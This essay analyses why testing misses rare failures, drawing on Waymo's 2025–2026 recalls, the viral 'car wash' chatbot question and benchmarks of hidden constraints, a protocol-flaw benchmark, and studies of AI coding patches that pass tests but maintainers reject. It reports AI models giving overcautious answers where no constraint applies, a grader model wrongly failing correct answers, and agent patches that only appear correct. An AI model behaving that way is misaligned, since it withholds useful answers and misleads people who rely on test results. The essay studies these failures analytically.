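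Here the software stopped and asked for help when it was unsure, as a developer would want, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and no probable cause, but this sequence does not depend on the feature that Waymo had corrected. Once the assistant reports that the signals are off, there is no reason for the car to wait, whatever priority its software gives to keeping out of the way. NHTSA had already asked about this possibility in early December, when it told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which a car or an assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus.

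In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query is not a finding of fault, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

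Most of the violations came after the fix, so the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have made violations less frequent. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. For example, if there were three violations a week for nine weeks and then one a week for 36 weeks of school, there would be 27 before the fix and 36 after it, even though the fix had cut the rate by two thirds.

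Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A violation leads to a citation only if a police officer learns of it and issues one. By mid-November 2025, Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, while Austin alone had documented about 19 violations. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

### What the software recognised and how the car responded

A driving system can fail to recognise a situation, or it can recognise it and respond wrongly. Suppose it fails to recognise a certain situation with probability $m$ and, when it does recognise it, responds wrongly with probability $a$. If a failure to recognise always leads to the wrong response, the total probability of failure is

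$$m+(1-m)\,a .$$

With $m=10\%$ and $a=20\%$, the car fails 28% of the time. If developers made recognition perfect, the car would still fail 20% of the time.

The flood recall of May 2026 concerned $a$. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". It drove into the flooded lane, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but the car has to stop if the water may be too deep to cross, because it will already be in the water by the time the depth is certain. More pictures of floods in the training data would not have changed this response.

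Waymo had no software fix ready for the 3,791 vehicles in that recall. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where they could drive, so they would be less likely to encounter flooding on high-speed roads.

The freeway incidents involved both kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in April in which its cars did not recognise signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. The remedy addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All driverless vehicles had it by 29 June.

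Waymo had further incidents in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* also describes a Waymo trying, on 6 November, to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic so that officers could clear debris. California barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles but still had no remedy. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances". That explanation leaves open whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and drove in anyway.

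The second recall filed that day concerned police hand signals, and its cause is clearer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts a crash on 8 May, based on the filing. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal, but it did not keep the car stopped once the officer was out of sight, although the order still applied. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

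| Incident | What the software had recognised | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A school bus to stop for | Stopped or slowed, then drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Possibly a bus with active signals | Stopped, asked, and drove on after a wrong answer |
| Flood, 20 April 2026 | Possibly impassable water | Slowed and drove in |
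| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not the closure signs | Drove into construction zones |
| Police officer, 8 May 2026 | An order to stop | Stopped, then moved once the officer was out of view |

In four of the five rows, the car had at least tentatively detected the bus, flood or officer. A reviewer who checked only for detection would have passed the system in those cases.

### How a random test misses a rare situation

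Suppose that one road situation in 2,000 is of a particular kind, and that developers test the system on 1,000 situations picked at random. Each pick has a probability of $1-1/2000$ of being something else, so the probability that the test contains no case of this kind is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61 .$$

A system that always fails in this situation and never fails elsewhere is right 99.95% of the time. If it is tested on 1,000 random situations, it scores 100% in 61% of tests. In another 30%, exactly one case turns up and the system scores 99.9%, which its developers might easily dismiss as bad luck. They would need to test about 6,000 random situations to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

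A clean result still has some value, and the *rule of three* gives a rough measure of it. Suppose a system has gone through $n$ independent trials without a failure, and its true probability of failure on each is $p$. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that the result leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln(1-p)=\frac{\ln 0.05}{n}\approx-\frac{3}{n}.$$

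For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. This is the upper 95% confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, a run of $n$ trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. That is six times the failure rate of the system in the example, so passing the test is no reason to think that system safe.

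The bound also means that $n$ trials without a failure are compatible with an average of three failures in the next $n$. In a January 2026 statement that Blad quotes, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, a week without a violation is compatible with a rate of one violation in 1,000 encounters, or an average of three a week.

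To apply the rule to school buses, $n$ has to be the number of encounters with stopped school buses rather than miles driven, since most miles include no such encounter. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than 1% of stopped buses, a developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure. If one situation in 2,000 involves a stopped school bus, a random test would need about 600,000 situations to include 300 of them. Developers can stage or simulate the encounters instead, but then the bound applies only to encounters like the ones they staged or simulated.

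The trials must also be independent and use the software now on the road. Waymo's cars all run much the same program, so when several of them meet the same layout of cones, they are likely to make the same mistake. Seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. For the same reason, seven cars passing such a site safely would add little evidence about other sites. Each new release can also change behaviour that earlier miles seemed to have established, as the August version did.

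### Why a fix can work on every known example

Engineers usually correct a fault by finding its cause in recorded incidents, changing the software, and replaying the incidents to check that the car now behaves properly. Suppose all 12 incidents behind Waymo's citations had passed such a replay. For 12 trials, the exact version of the rule gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, which is already weak. Even that bound would not apply, because the engineers would have designed the change around those 12 incidents, making the replay closer to a test on training data than to a held-out test.

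Recorded incidents also tend to come from whatever cause is most common. Suppose that a feature like the one Waymo described makes cars pass a stopped bus in one encounter in 1,000, and that all other causes together add one in 20,000. Each incident then has a probability of 20/21 of coming from the common cause, and the probability that all 12 do is

$$\left(\frac{20}{21}\right)^{12}\approx 0.56 .$$

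More often than not, the engineers would see a single cause, remove it completely and have no recorded example of any other. At 3,000 encounters a week, the remaining causes would still produce a violation about every seven weeks. These numbers are invented, but under them we would expect violations like those after November 2025. The remote assistant's wrong answer may be one of the remaining causes, and recognition may be another. When an Austin television station asked about a later violation, Waymo replied that it was collecting data with the district on "various light patterns" (quoted by Koopman).

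Waymo's June freeway remedy was broader than its school bus update because it changed recognition, priorities and speed together, but it did not prevent the incidents in October and November. A police car weaving across the lanes to slow traffic also closes the road, but it looks nothing like a row of cones. Because Waymo developed the remedy from construction zones, the remedy gave little assurance that its cars would handle that kind of closure.

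Taking cars off freeways or away from likely floods avoids this difficulty because the company doesn't need to know every cause. The cars rarely or never meet the situation, so $Q(x)$ in the earlier notation is zero or close to it. The company still has to predict where the situation will arise, which is easy for freeways and harder for floods. School buses are in between, because they run at known hours but all over a city.

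### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's overall record is good. In June 2026, it claimed more than 170 million driverless miles and a thirteenfold reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries compared with human drivers, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Rivers cites a later claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* mentions a peer-reviewed study by the company that found a significantly lower crash rate. It also mentions three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, none of them considered Waymo's fault. These are largely the company's own numbers, but even if the thirteenfold reduction were greatly overstated, Waymo's cars would still have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

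If the numbers are roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's on the same roads would prevent many serious injuries. That matters to a person choosing a taxi and to a city deciding whether to allow the service at all. Austin's schools had asked about something narrower. Waymo's reply to the television station began with its average, 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and an average like that can hide a very bad category. Let $w_c$ be the share of human drivers' crashes that happen in category $c$, and $\rho_c$ the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate there. For the same mix of driving, the overall ratio is

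$$\rho=\sum_c w_c\,\rho_c .$$

Suppose one category accounts for one in 2,000 crashes among human drivers. If Waymo's cars crash 100 times as often as human drivers in that category and 92% less often in all others, then $\rho = 0.9995\times0.08+0.0005\times100\approx0.13$. The company could truthfully report 87% fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

Waymo reported no collisions from the defect and said in its recall filing that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That argument is reasonable, but the data behind it are thin. If Austin's 19 violations were independent trials with no collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per violation would be about 15%, though nothing suggests that the actual risk is anywhere near that high.

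Waymo can defend itself better by comparing how often its cars and human drivers illegally pass school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so if a city keeps the taxis off the road at school hours, the human drivers who replace them may not stop either. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. But the filing contains no rates for either human drivers or Waymo's cars, so outsiders can't check the company's belief that its cars now do better.

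Even a favourable comparison would not settle whether Waymo should have kept driving at school hours, because it could have suspended only part of its service. It withdrew from freeways and flood-prone roads while it worked on remedies, and kept the rest of the service running. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations when it has proof that its software is breaking a traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

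## The car wash question and constraints nobody states

Waymo's engineers knew that their cars had to stop for school buses, but many requests to a chatbot leave out the condition that decides the answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a well-known example to a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026. The user told four chatbots that a car needed washing and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the dirty car at home. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means* quotes one model's explanation that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than walking. Walking would be good advice for almost any other errand over such a short distance.

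John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty, the *frame problem*, in 1969. A program that reasons about an action has to work out both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged, and nobody can write down every such fact in advance. The relevant fact here is that walking leaves the car where it is.

### The survey of 53 models

Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to a much larger group of models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. According to felix089's Hacker News announcement, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 models chose "drive" on a single run, and only five of them did so in all ten repeats. GPT-5 chose it in seven out of ten. A summary by daily.dev names the five as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0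 Flash Lite. The last is a small, cheap model older than GPT-5, which suggests that answering "drive" may not take better reasoning.

The same summary reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5. The survey firm Rapidata collected their answers through short optional questions inside mobile apps. Some people probably tapped an answer without thinking, so the figure likely understates how many would choose "drive" if they thought about the question.

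Other critics blamed the question. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both would work, so a helpful listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the visit is only to ask about prices. The forced choice also ruled out a clarifying question. This is a reasonable defence of the answer "walk", but it does not fit the reason that IBM quotes, which includes the time needed to start the car. That time matters only if the car is at home with the user.

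### How distance competes with the goal

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, examined how models arrive at "walk". The researchers used six open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. They set the distance to 100 metres and measured directly, without generating any text, how probable each answer was. If $p_w$ is the probability of "walk" and $p_d$ that of "drive", the score for a prompt is the natural logarithm of the odds of walking,

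$$s=\ln\frac{p_w}{p_d},$$

so a positive score favours walking. All six models favoured walking on each of six phrasings. The average scores ranged from 2.2, which means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, to 13.8, or about a million to one.

The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time and recorded how much the score changed. When they replaced each phrase with its opposite ("100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal), changing the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much effect as changing the goal across six models. The revised paper also reports ratios for vaguer replacements, such as "take care of something" for the goal, which range from 1.2 to 18.7 for the same models. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

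In their other, more informative experiment, they varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer for coffee depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always "drive", so a model that reasoned correctly would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape in every model. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking at every distance tested below 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and below 2 kilometres for the car wash. Needing to wash the car lowered the curve but did not change how the model responded to distance.

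The revision adds a seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, which answered "drive" on all six phrasings. But its car wash curve also followed its coffee shop curve. The goal lowered its score by 2.5 on average, almost the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which answered "walk" every time. GPT-OSS-120B answered differently because it started with only a weak preference for walking, so a shift of that size was enough to reverse its answer.

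### A benchmark of 500 questions

Li and colleagues wrote 500 questions, which they call the Heuristic Override Benchmark, to see whether the problem extended beyond car washes. Each tempting answer relies on a cue that is usually helpful, much as the sepsis model relied on doctors' orders. The cue is that an option is near, fast or cheap, or that its name sounds right. The constraints fall into five families.

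- *Presence*: something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- *Capability*: the chosen means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
- *Validity*: a precondition fails, for example because the car has a flat tyre.
- *Scope*: the place does not offer the service, as when a petrol station doesn't repair tyres.
- *Procedure*: a step or a time is wrong, for instance because the shop has closed.

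The researchers asked 14 models each question ten times and counted a question as correct only if all ten answers were. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%, and the first version of the paper presented this as evidence that no model reliably overrides the tempting cue. It also reported that 12 of the 14 models did worse when questions were rewritten so that the constraint no longer applied. For example, a model that correctly answered "drive" when the car needed washing might also answer "drive" when the errand was to pick up a gift card from the car wash.

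The revised paper focuses on this oddity. Only 142 of the 500 questions were basic items with an active constraint, and 141 were rewrites without the constraint, so the headline score mixed two opposite kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.5% on the basic items and 60.3% on the rewrites. The rewrites were also poor controls, because their length differed from the originals by an average of ten words and they often changed the errand.

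### Paired questions

Suppose a test consists of questions like the original, where the right answer is always "drive". To build a paired test, the researchers would add a second version of each question with one fact changed. For example, the car might already be at the car wash, which makes "walk" the right answer. The table compares four imaginary models.

| How the model answers | Ordinary items right | Items without the constraint right | Both right |
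|---|---|---|---|
| Always "drive" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "walk" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Notices the change in 80% of pairs, otherwise "walk" | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Notices the change in 80% of pairs, otherwise "drive" | 100% | 80% | 80% |

A test made only of ordinary items gives the first and last models the same perfect score, and ranks both above the third, which notices as much as the fourth. Li and colleagues therefore measure *selectivity*,

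$$S=p_A-p_R ,$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that the model chooses the cautious option (the one that would satisfy the constraint) when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ is the probability that it does so when the researchers have removed it. To see why the subtraction works, suppose a model notices whether the constraint applies in a share $k$ of pairs, and otherwise picks the cautious option with probability $b$. Then

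$$p_A=k+(1-k)\,b,\qquad p_R=(1-k)\,b,\qquad S=k .$$

The general habit $b$ raises both probabilities equally and cancels out.

Their new test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version and two auditors confirmed that nothing else had changed. They dropped 24 candidates, including one with the identifier of the original car wash scenario, which failed validation even after a rewrite. The records do not include the criterion it missed, but the failure lends some support to critics who found the question odd.

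Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The table gives selectivity in percentage points, and the last column covers the 16 scenarios of the car wash type.

| Model | Constraint active, right | Constraint removed, right | Selectivity | Presence items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 87.6 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 84.3 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 82.6 | 100% |
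| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 79.5 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 71.4 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 65.2 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 63.7 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 61.0 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 41.0 | 28% |

Every model did better with the constraint than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on ordinary items but fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary items but is less selective because it chooses the cautious option more often when it misses the difference ($b$ in the formula is about 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B). This is consistent with the counts by scenario, where GPT-5.4 usually switched its answer correctly in 63 of the 100 pairs, chose the cautious option in both versions of 29, and followed the tempting cue in both versions of 8.

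The best models have therefore largely stopped missing hidden constraints in simple everyday questions, and their remaining errors are mostly overcautious answers. Weaker models still miss constraints like the one in the car wash question. The models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. Developers have released stronger models since July, and these may do better. But the viral question may also have entered the training data of recent models, so a correct answer to it is now weak evidence that a model notices hidden constraints.

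The test is limited because a Claude model drafted the scenarios, all of them are in English, and a forced choice between two actions is narrower than the advice people usually ask for. Excessive caution also does little harm in these examples, since driving 100 metres for a gift card wastes only a little petrol. In other situations, it may do as much harm as the opposite error.

### Prompts and graders

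If a model overlooks what a task requires, an obvious remedy is to make it list the requirements first. Li and colleagues cite a study by Heejin Jo in which a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car wash question from 30% to 85%. The first version of their paper reported gains from such a prompt for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout on the 500 questions. GPT-5.4 improved on both the basic items and the rewrites without a constraint. Llama 4 Scout's share of questions with all ten answers right rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it improved on the rewrites. On the basic items, which the prompt was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

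On CORE-100, GPT-5.4's improvement disappeared. The researchers tested four models with three prompts, which asked them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity, of 4.1 points, that survived correction for multiple comparisons. Listing conditions didn't change GPT-5.4's accuracy on ordinary items, but it raised the model's rate of overcaution by 4.9 points. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was missing. It reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 84 points to about 53 but barely changed its results on ordinary items, so a test with only ordinary items would have shown no harm. The researchers tested only one wording of each prompt, and other wordings might work better.

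Adding a clause that states the constraint, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's score on ordinary items from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made no difference. But users can only add such a clause if they have already thought of the constraint.

Automatic graders can make the opposite mistake by applying a constraint that is absent. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to grade 480 answers and told it which constraint each scenario tested. It graded the ordinary items perfectly, but on items without the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

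### What happens inside the model

A model that misses the constraint in the car wash question can usually explain what a car wash is. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examined two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that models represent the constraint internally but fail to act on it.

A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. At every layer, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier whose only input is the activations, to distinguish prompts with the constraint from versions without it. On scenarios not used in training, the best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the right answer (rank correlations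 of 0.13 and 0.22, respectively).

They then tried *activation patching*. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint, saved one layer's activations at the end of the prompt, and copied them into the same layer while the model processed the ordinary prompt. In Qwen3-14B, the average log-odds of the right answer rose from 1.4 (about 4 to 1) to 7.8 (about 2,400 to 1). On prompts without the constraint, the log-odds fell by only 0.8. In GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure had almost no effect.

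The patching result shows that information about the constraint can change Qwen3-14B's answer. It does not show that this information was present in the model when it processed the ordinary prompt, because the copied activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint. The evidence for that comes from the probes, which may be detecting something simpler. The two versions of a scenario differ in wording, and a probe at layer 3 of Qwen3-14B, very early in the network, was already right 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that patching several layers at once might have worked in GPT-OSS-20B. The title's claim is plausible, but patching one layer in each of two models does not establish it.

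The same paper claims that prompts such as "think step by step" cut accuracy on items without the constraint by 28 to 65 points. The later CORE-100 results show no similar effect except the 31-point rise in overcaution with the fourth prompt on DeepSeek R1. Li, Krishnan and Padman collected their data in May, before human raters had validated the pairs, and a single AI model graded every answer. A grader that applies the constraint to every item would produce this kind of result. The paper's breakdown also includes a negative accuracy, which is impossible. The probes and patches did not use the grader, so these problems do not affect them.

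### Experimental protocols that cannot work

Anyone can see the mistake in the car wash answer once someone points it out. Scientific protocols, like software, have to meet requirements that specialists rarely write down, and a reader without the training may never notice when one isn't met. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) tests whether models can find such flaws. Experts wrote 683 plans for experiments that measure the body, for example with radar, electrodes or motion sensors. They labelled 232 as valid, 74 as having a minor issue and 377 as fatally flawed, meaning nobody could carry them out as described.

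One fatally flawed plan uses radar to monitor a person's vital signs. It specifies standard hardware, signal filtering and a clinical reference for comparison, but it puts a 5 mm aluminium plate between the radar and the person. Radar cannot pass through the plate, so it cannot detect the vital signs. Another plan tests a blood pressure sensor on healthy volunteers by comparing its readings with those from a catheter in an artery. Inserting the catheter is invasive, and clinicians would not do it without a medical reason. Models missed both flaws. Liu and colleagues call this *scaffold bias*, in which a model treats a complete, professional-looking procedure as evidence that the experiment is possible.

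They tested six models with four ways of prompting and scored each combination by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds),

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average over the three labels. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash with a majority vote over three answers, reached 53.0%. A crude search for keywords reached 43.0%, although the researchers had used the correct labels to tune it. The usual measure, accuracy, again rewards a constant answer. Calling every plan fatally flawed is right 55.2% of the time, and 17 of the 24 combinations did worse than that.

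The best combination missed 76 fatal flaws, about a fifth of the total. In 41 of these cases, the model did not mention the problem, and in 35 it identified the problem but labelled it minor or acceptable. In the notation of the driving example, it failed to recognise a flaw with probability $m\approx 11\%$ and responded wrongly to a recognised flaw with probability $a\approx 10\%$. Better detection alone would still leave nearly half of the misses.

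Models are much more likely to miss a flaw when the plan doesn't show it openly. Before testing any model, Liu and colleagues ranked 12 kinds of fatal flaw by how much inference a reader needs to spot them. Some, such as a badly placed sensor, are apparent from the names of the equipment and body parts. Others, such as a signal too weak to stand out from the noise, require the reader to combine several details. Domain experts found 92.6% to 100% of the flaws of each kind. The models' recall was 24.2 percentage points below the experts' on the six most explicit kinds and 49.6 points below on the six most implicit. The correlation between the ranking and the models' miss rates was 0.81.

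That correlation is imprecise because it rests on only 12 kinds of flaw, but it stayed at 0.76 or above whichever kind the researchers left out. The experts' results also show that the implicit flaws are not simply harder for everyone. However, the plans were invented and cover one branch of biomedical research, and the gap is in recall, which a model could raise just by rejecting more plans. The models already flagged about 21% of the valid plans. When the researchers gave them an automatic report on the constraints a program can calculate, they flagged 14% of the valid plans but missed more of the fatal flaws.

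## Code that passes its tests and is refused by maintainers

Checking an experimental plan takes a specialist, but anyone with a computer can run a program and see what it does. Developers therefore rely heavily on *test suites*, which are collections of small programs that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. The code passes if every comparison succeeds.

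Much of the evidence on AI-written code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the set-up. A coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files and run commands, receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to produce a *patch*, a set of edits that solves it. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote and the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while regression tests check that whatever worked before still works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, checked by human reviewers.

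### Three passing tests and a wrong function

Suppose a website shows ten search results per page, and a developer asks an AI system for a function that computes how many pages $n$ results need. The system returns

$$f(n)=\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10}\right\rfloor+1 ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The developer tests it on a small, a medium and a large case. Seven results should need 1 page, 25 should need 3, and 101 should need 11. The function passes all three tests. But for 20 results it gives 3 pages, the last of them empty, and it makes the same mistake for every other multiple of ten.

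The three tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would show 100%. Three random inputs would probably miss the fault too, since there is a 73% chance that none of them is a multiple of ten. A developer who realises that a full last page is a special case can catch the fault with one test.

A test suite is generally a finite list of inputs $x_i$ with expected outputs $y_i$, and a function $f$ passes if $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$. But $f$ is correct if $f(x)\in Y(x)$ for every input $x$ that can occur, where $Y(x)$ is the set of acceptable outputs for $x$. A function can therefore pass the tests and still do anything on inputs they don't include.

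A test can also be too strict if it expects only one output when $Y(x)$ contains several. For zero results, the function above gives 1 page, whereas dividing by ten and rounding up gives 0. Some websites show a page that says "no results" and others show nothing. The developer did not say which to do, so a test that expected 0 would reject a valid solution.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, calls a patch plausible if it passes a particular test suite, and correct only if it does what the software is supposed to do across all its inputs. Before language models, early repair programs and novice human programmers already produced patches that passed the tests but broke other features.

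### Accepted patches that fail stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, using 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. One task asked agents to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, but the original test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text and would fail if it was stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which the tests check a function that makes text safe to display but never run the link-processing code that depends on it. A patch can therefore pass without a necessary change to that code.

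Yu and colleagues had a language model write more tests based on the problem and the developers' solution, and these caught at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had yet run raised the number only to 198. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, along with tests to catch them, which raised it to 251. As with the page function, testing for specific errors revealed more than running every line did.

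In total, 2,184 patches (19.8%) failed the stronger tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But new tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which the new tests required some detail of the developers' own solution, and corrected those tests before arriving at 2,184. Without those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches (15%) still fail. In a sample of 100 failed patches that they examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Only seven had boundary or off-by-one errors like the one in the page function.

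It is often unclear whether a patch is wrong. In an earlier audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, researchers took 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's selection of the developers' tests and ran the full set on them. Sixty-eight failed. The researchers also generated new inputs and found that 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' solution on at least one of them. They examined 77 of those patches by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. An automatic count such as 2,184 will include some undecidable cases like these.

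Agents also write their own tests, and passing those is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed AI-written tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model could revise its patches using the results of the AI-written tests, 251 passed and 64 of those (25%) failed the hidden tests. The revisions produced 22 more patches that passed the AI-written tests, but only eight more that passed both sets.

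### METR's study of maintainers

A *maintainer* is a developer who helps run a project and decides whether to *merge* a proposed change into the project's code. Developers propose changes in *pull requests*. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass the tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 code changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main analysis uses the 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each change, although they may sometimes have guessed.

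They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of these refusals concerned finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready. METR used the 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness. Suppose maintainers accept a good change with probability $q$ and never accept a bad one. If a share $a$ of a model's attempts are good, the share they accept is

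$$m=q\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{m}{q}.$$

With $q=0.68$, if the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected score is 50%. The test score needs no correction because all the human changes passed the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23% of tasks, or 33% after the correction. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass.

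The correction relies on only 47 human changes, so the 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 54% to 80%, which puts the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's own intervals do not include this uncertainty. The correction also overstates the gap if the maintainers recognised some of the human changes from their own projects, and understates it if they accepted some bad changes. The gap is still large under any of these assumptions. It was also about the same size when METR counted every change that was at least 80% of the way to being ready, so disagreements about finishing touches do not explain it.

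### Bad style and wrong code

Only some of the refusals show that the code was wrong. The maintainers could say that a change failed to solve the problem or had bugs, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A change with poor style may still work correctly, even if it makes the project harder to maintain.

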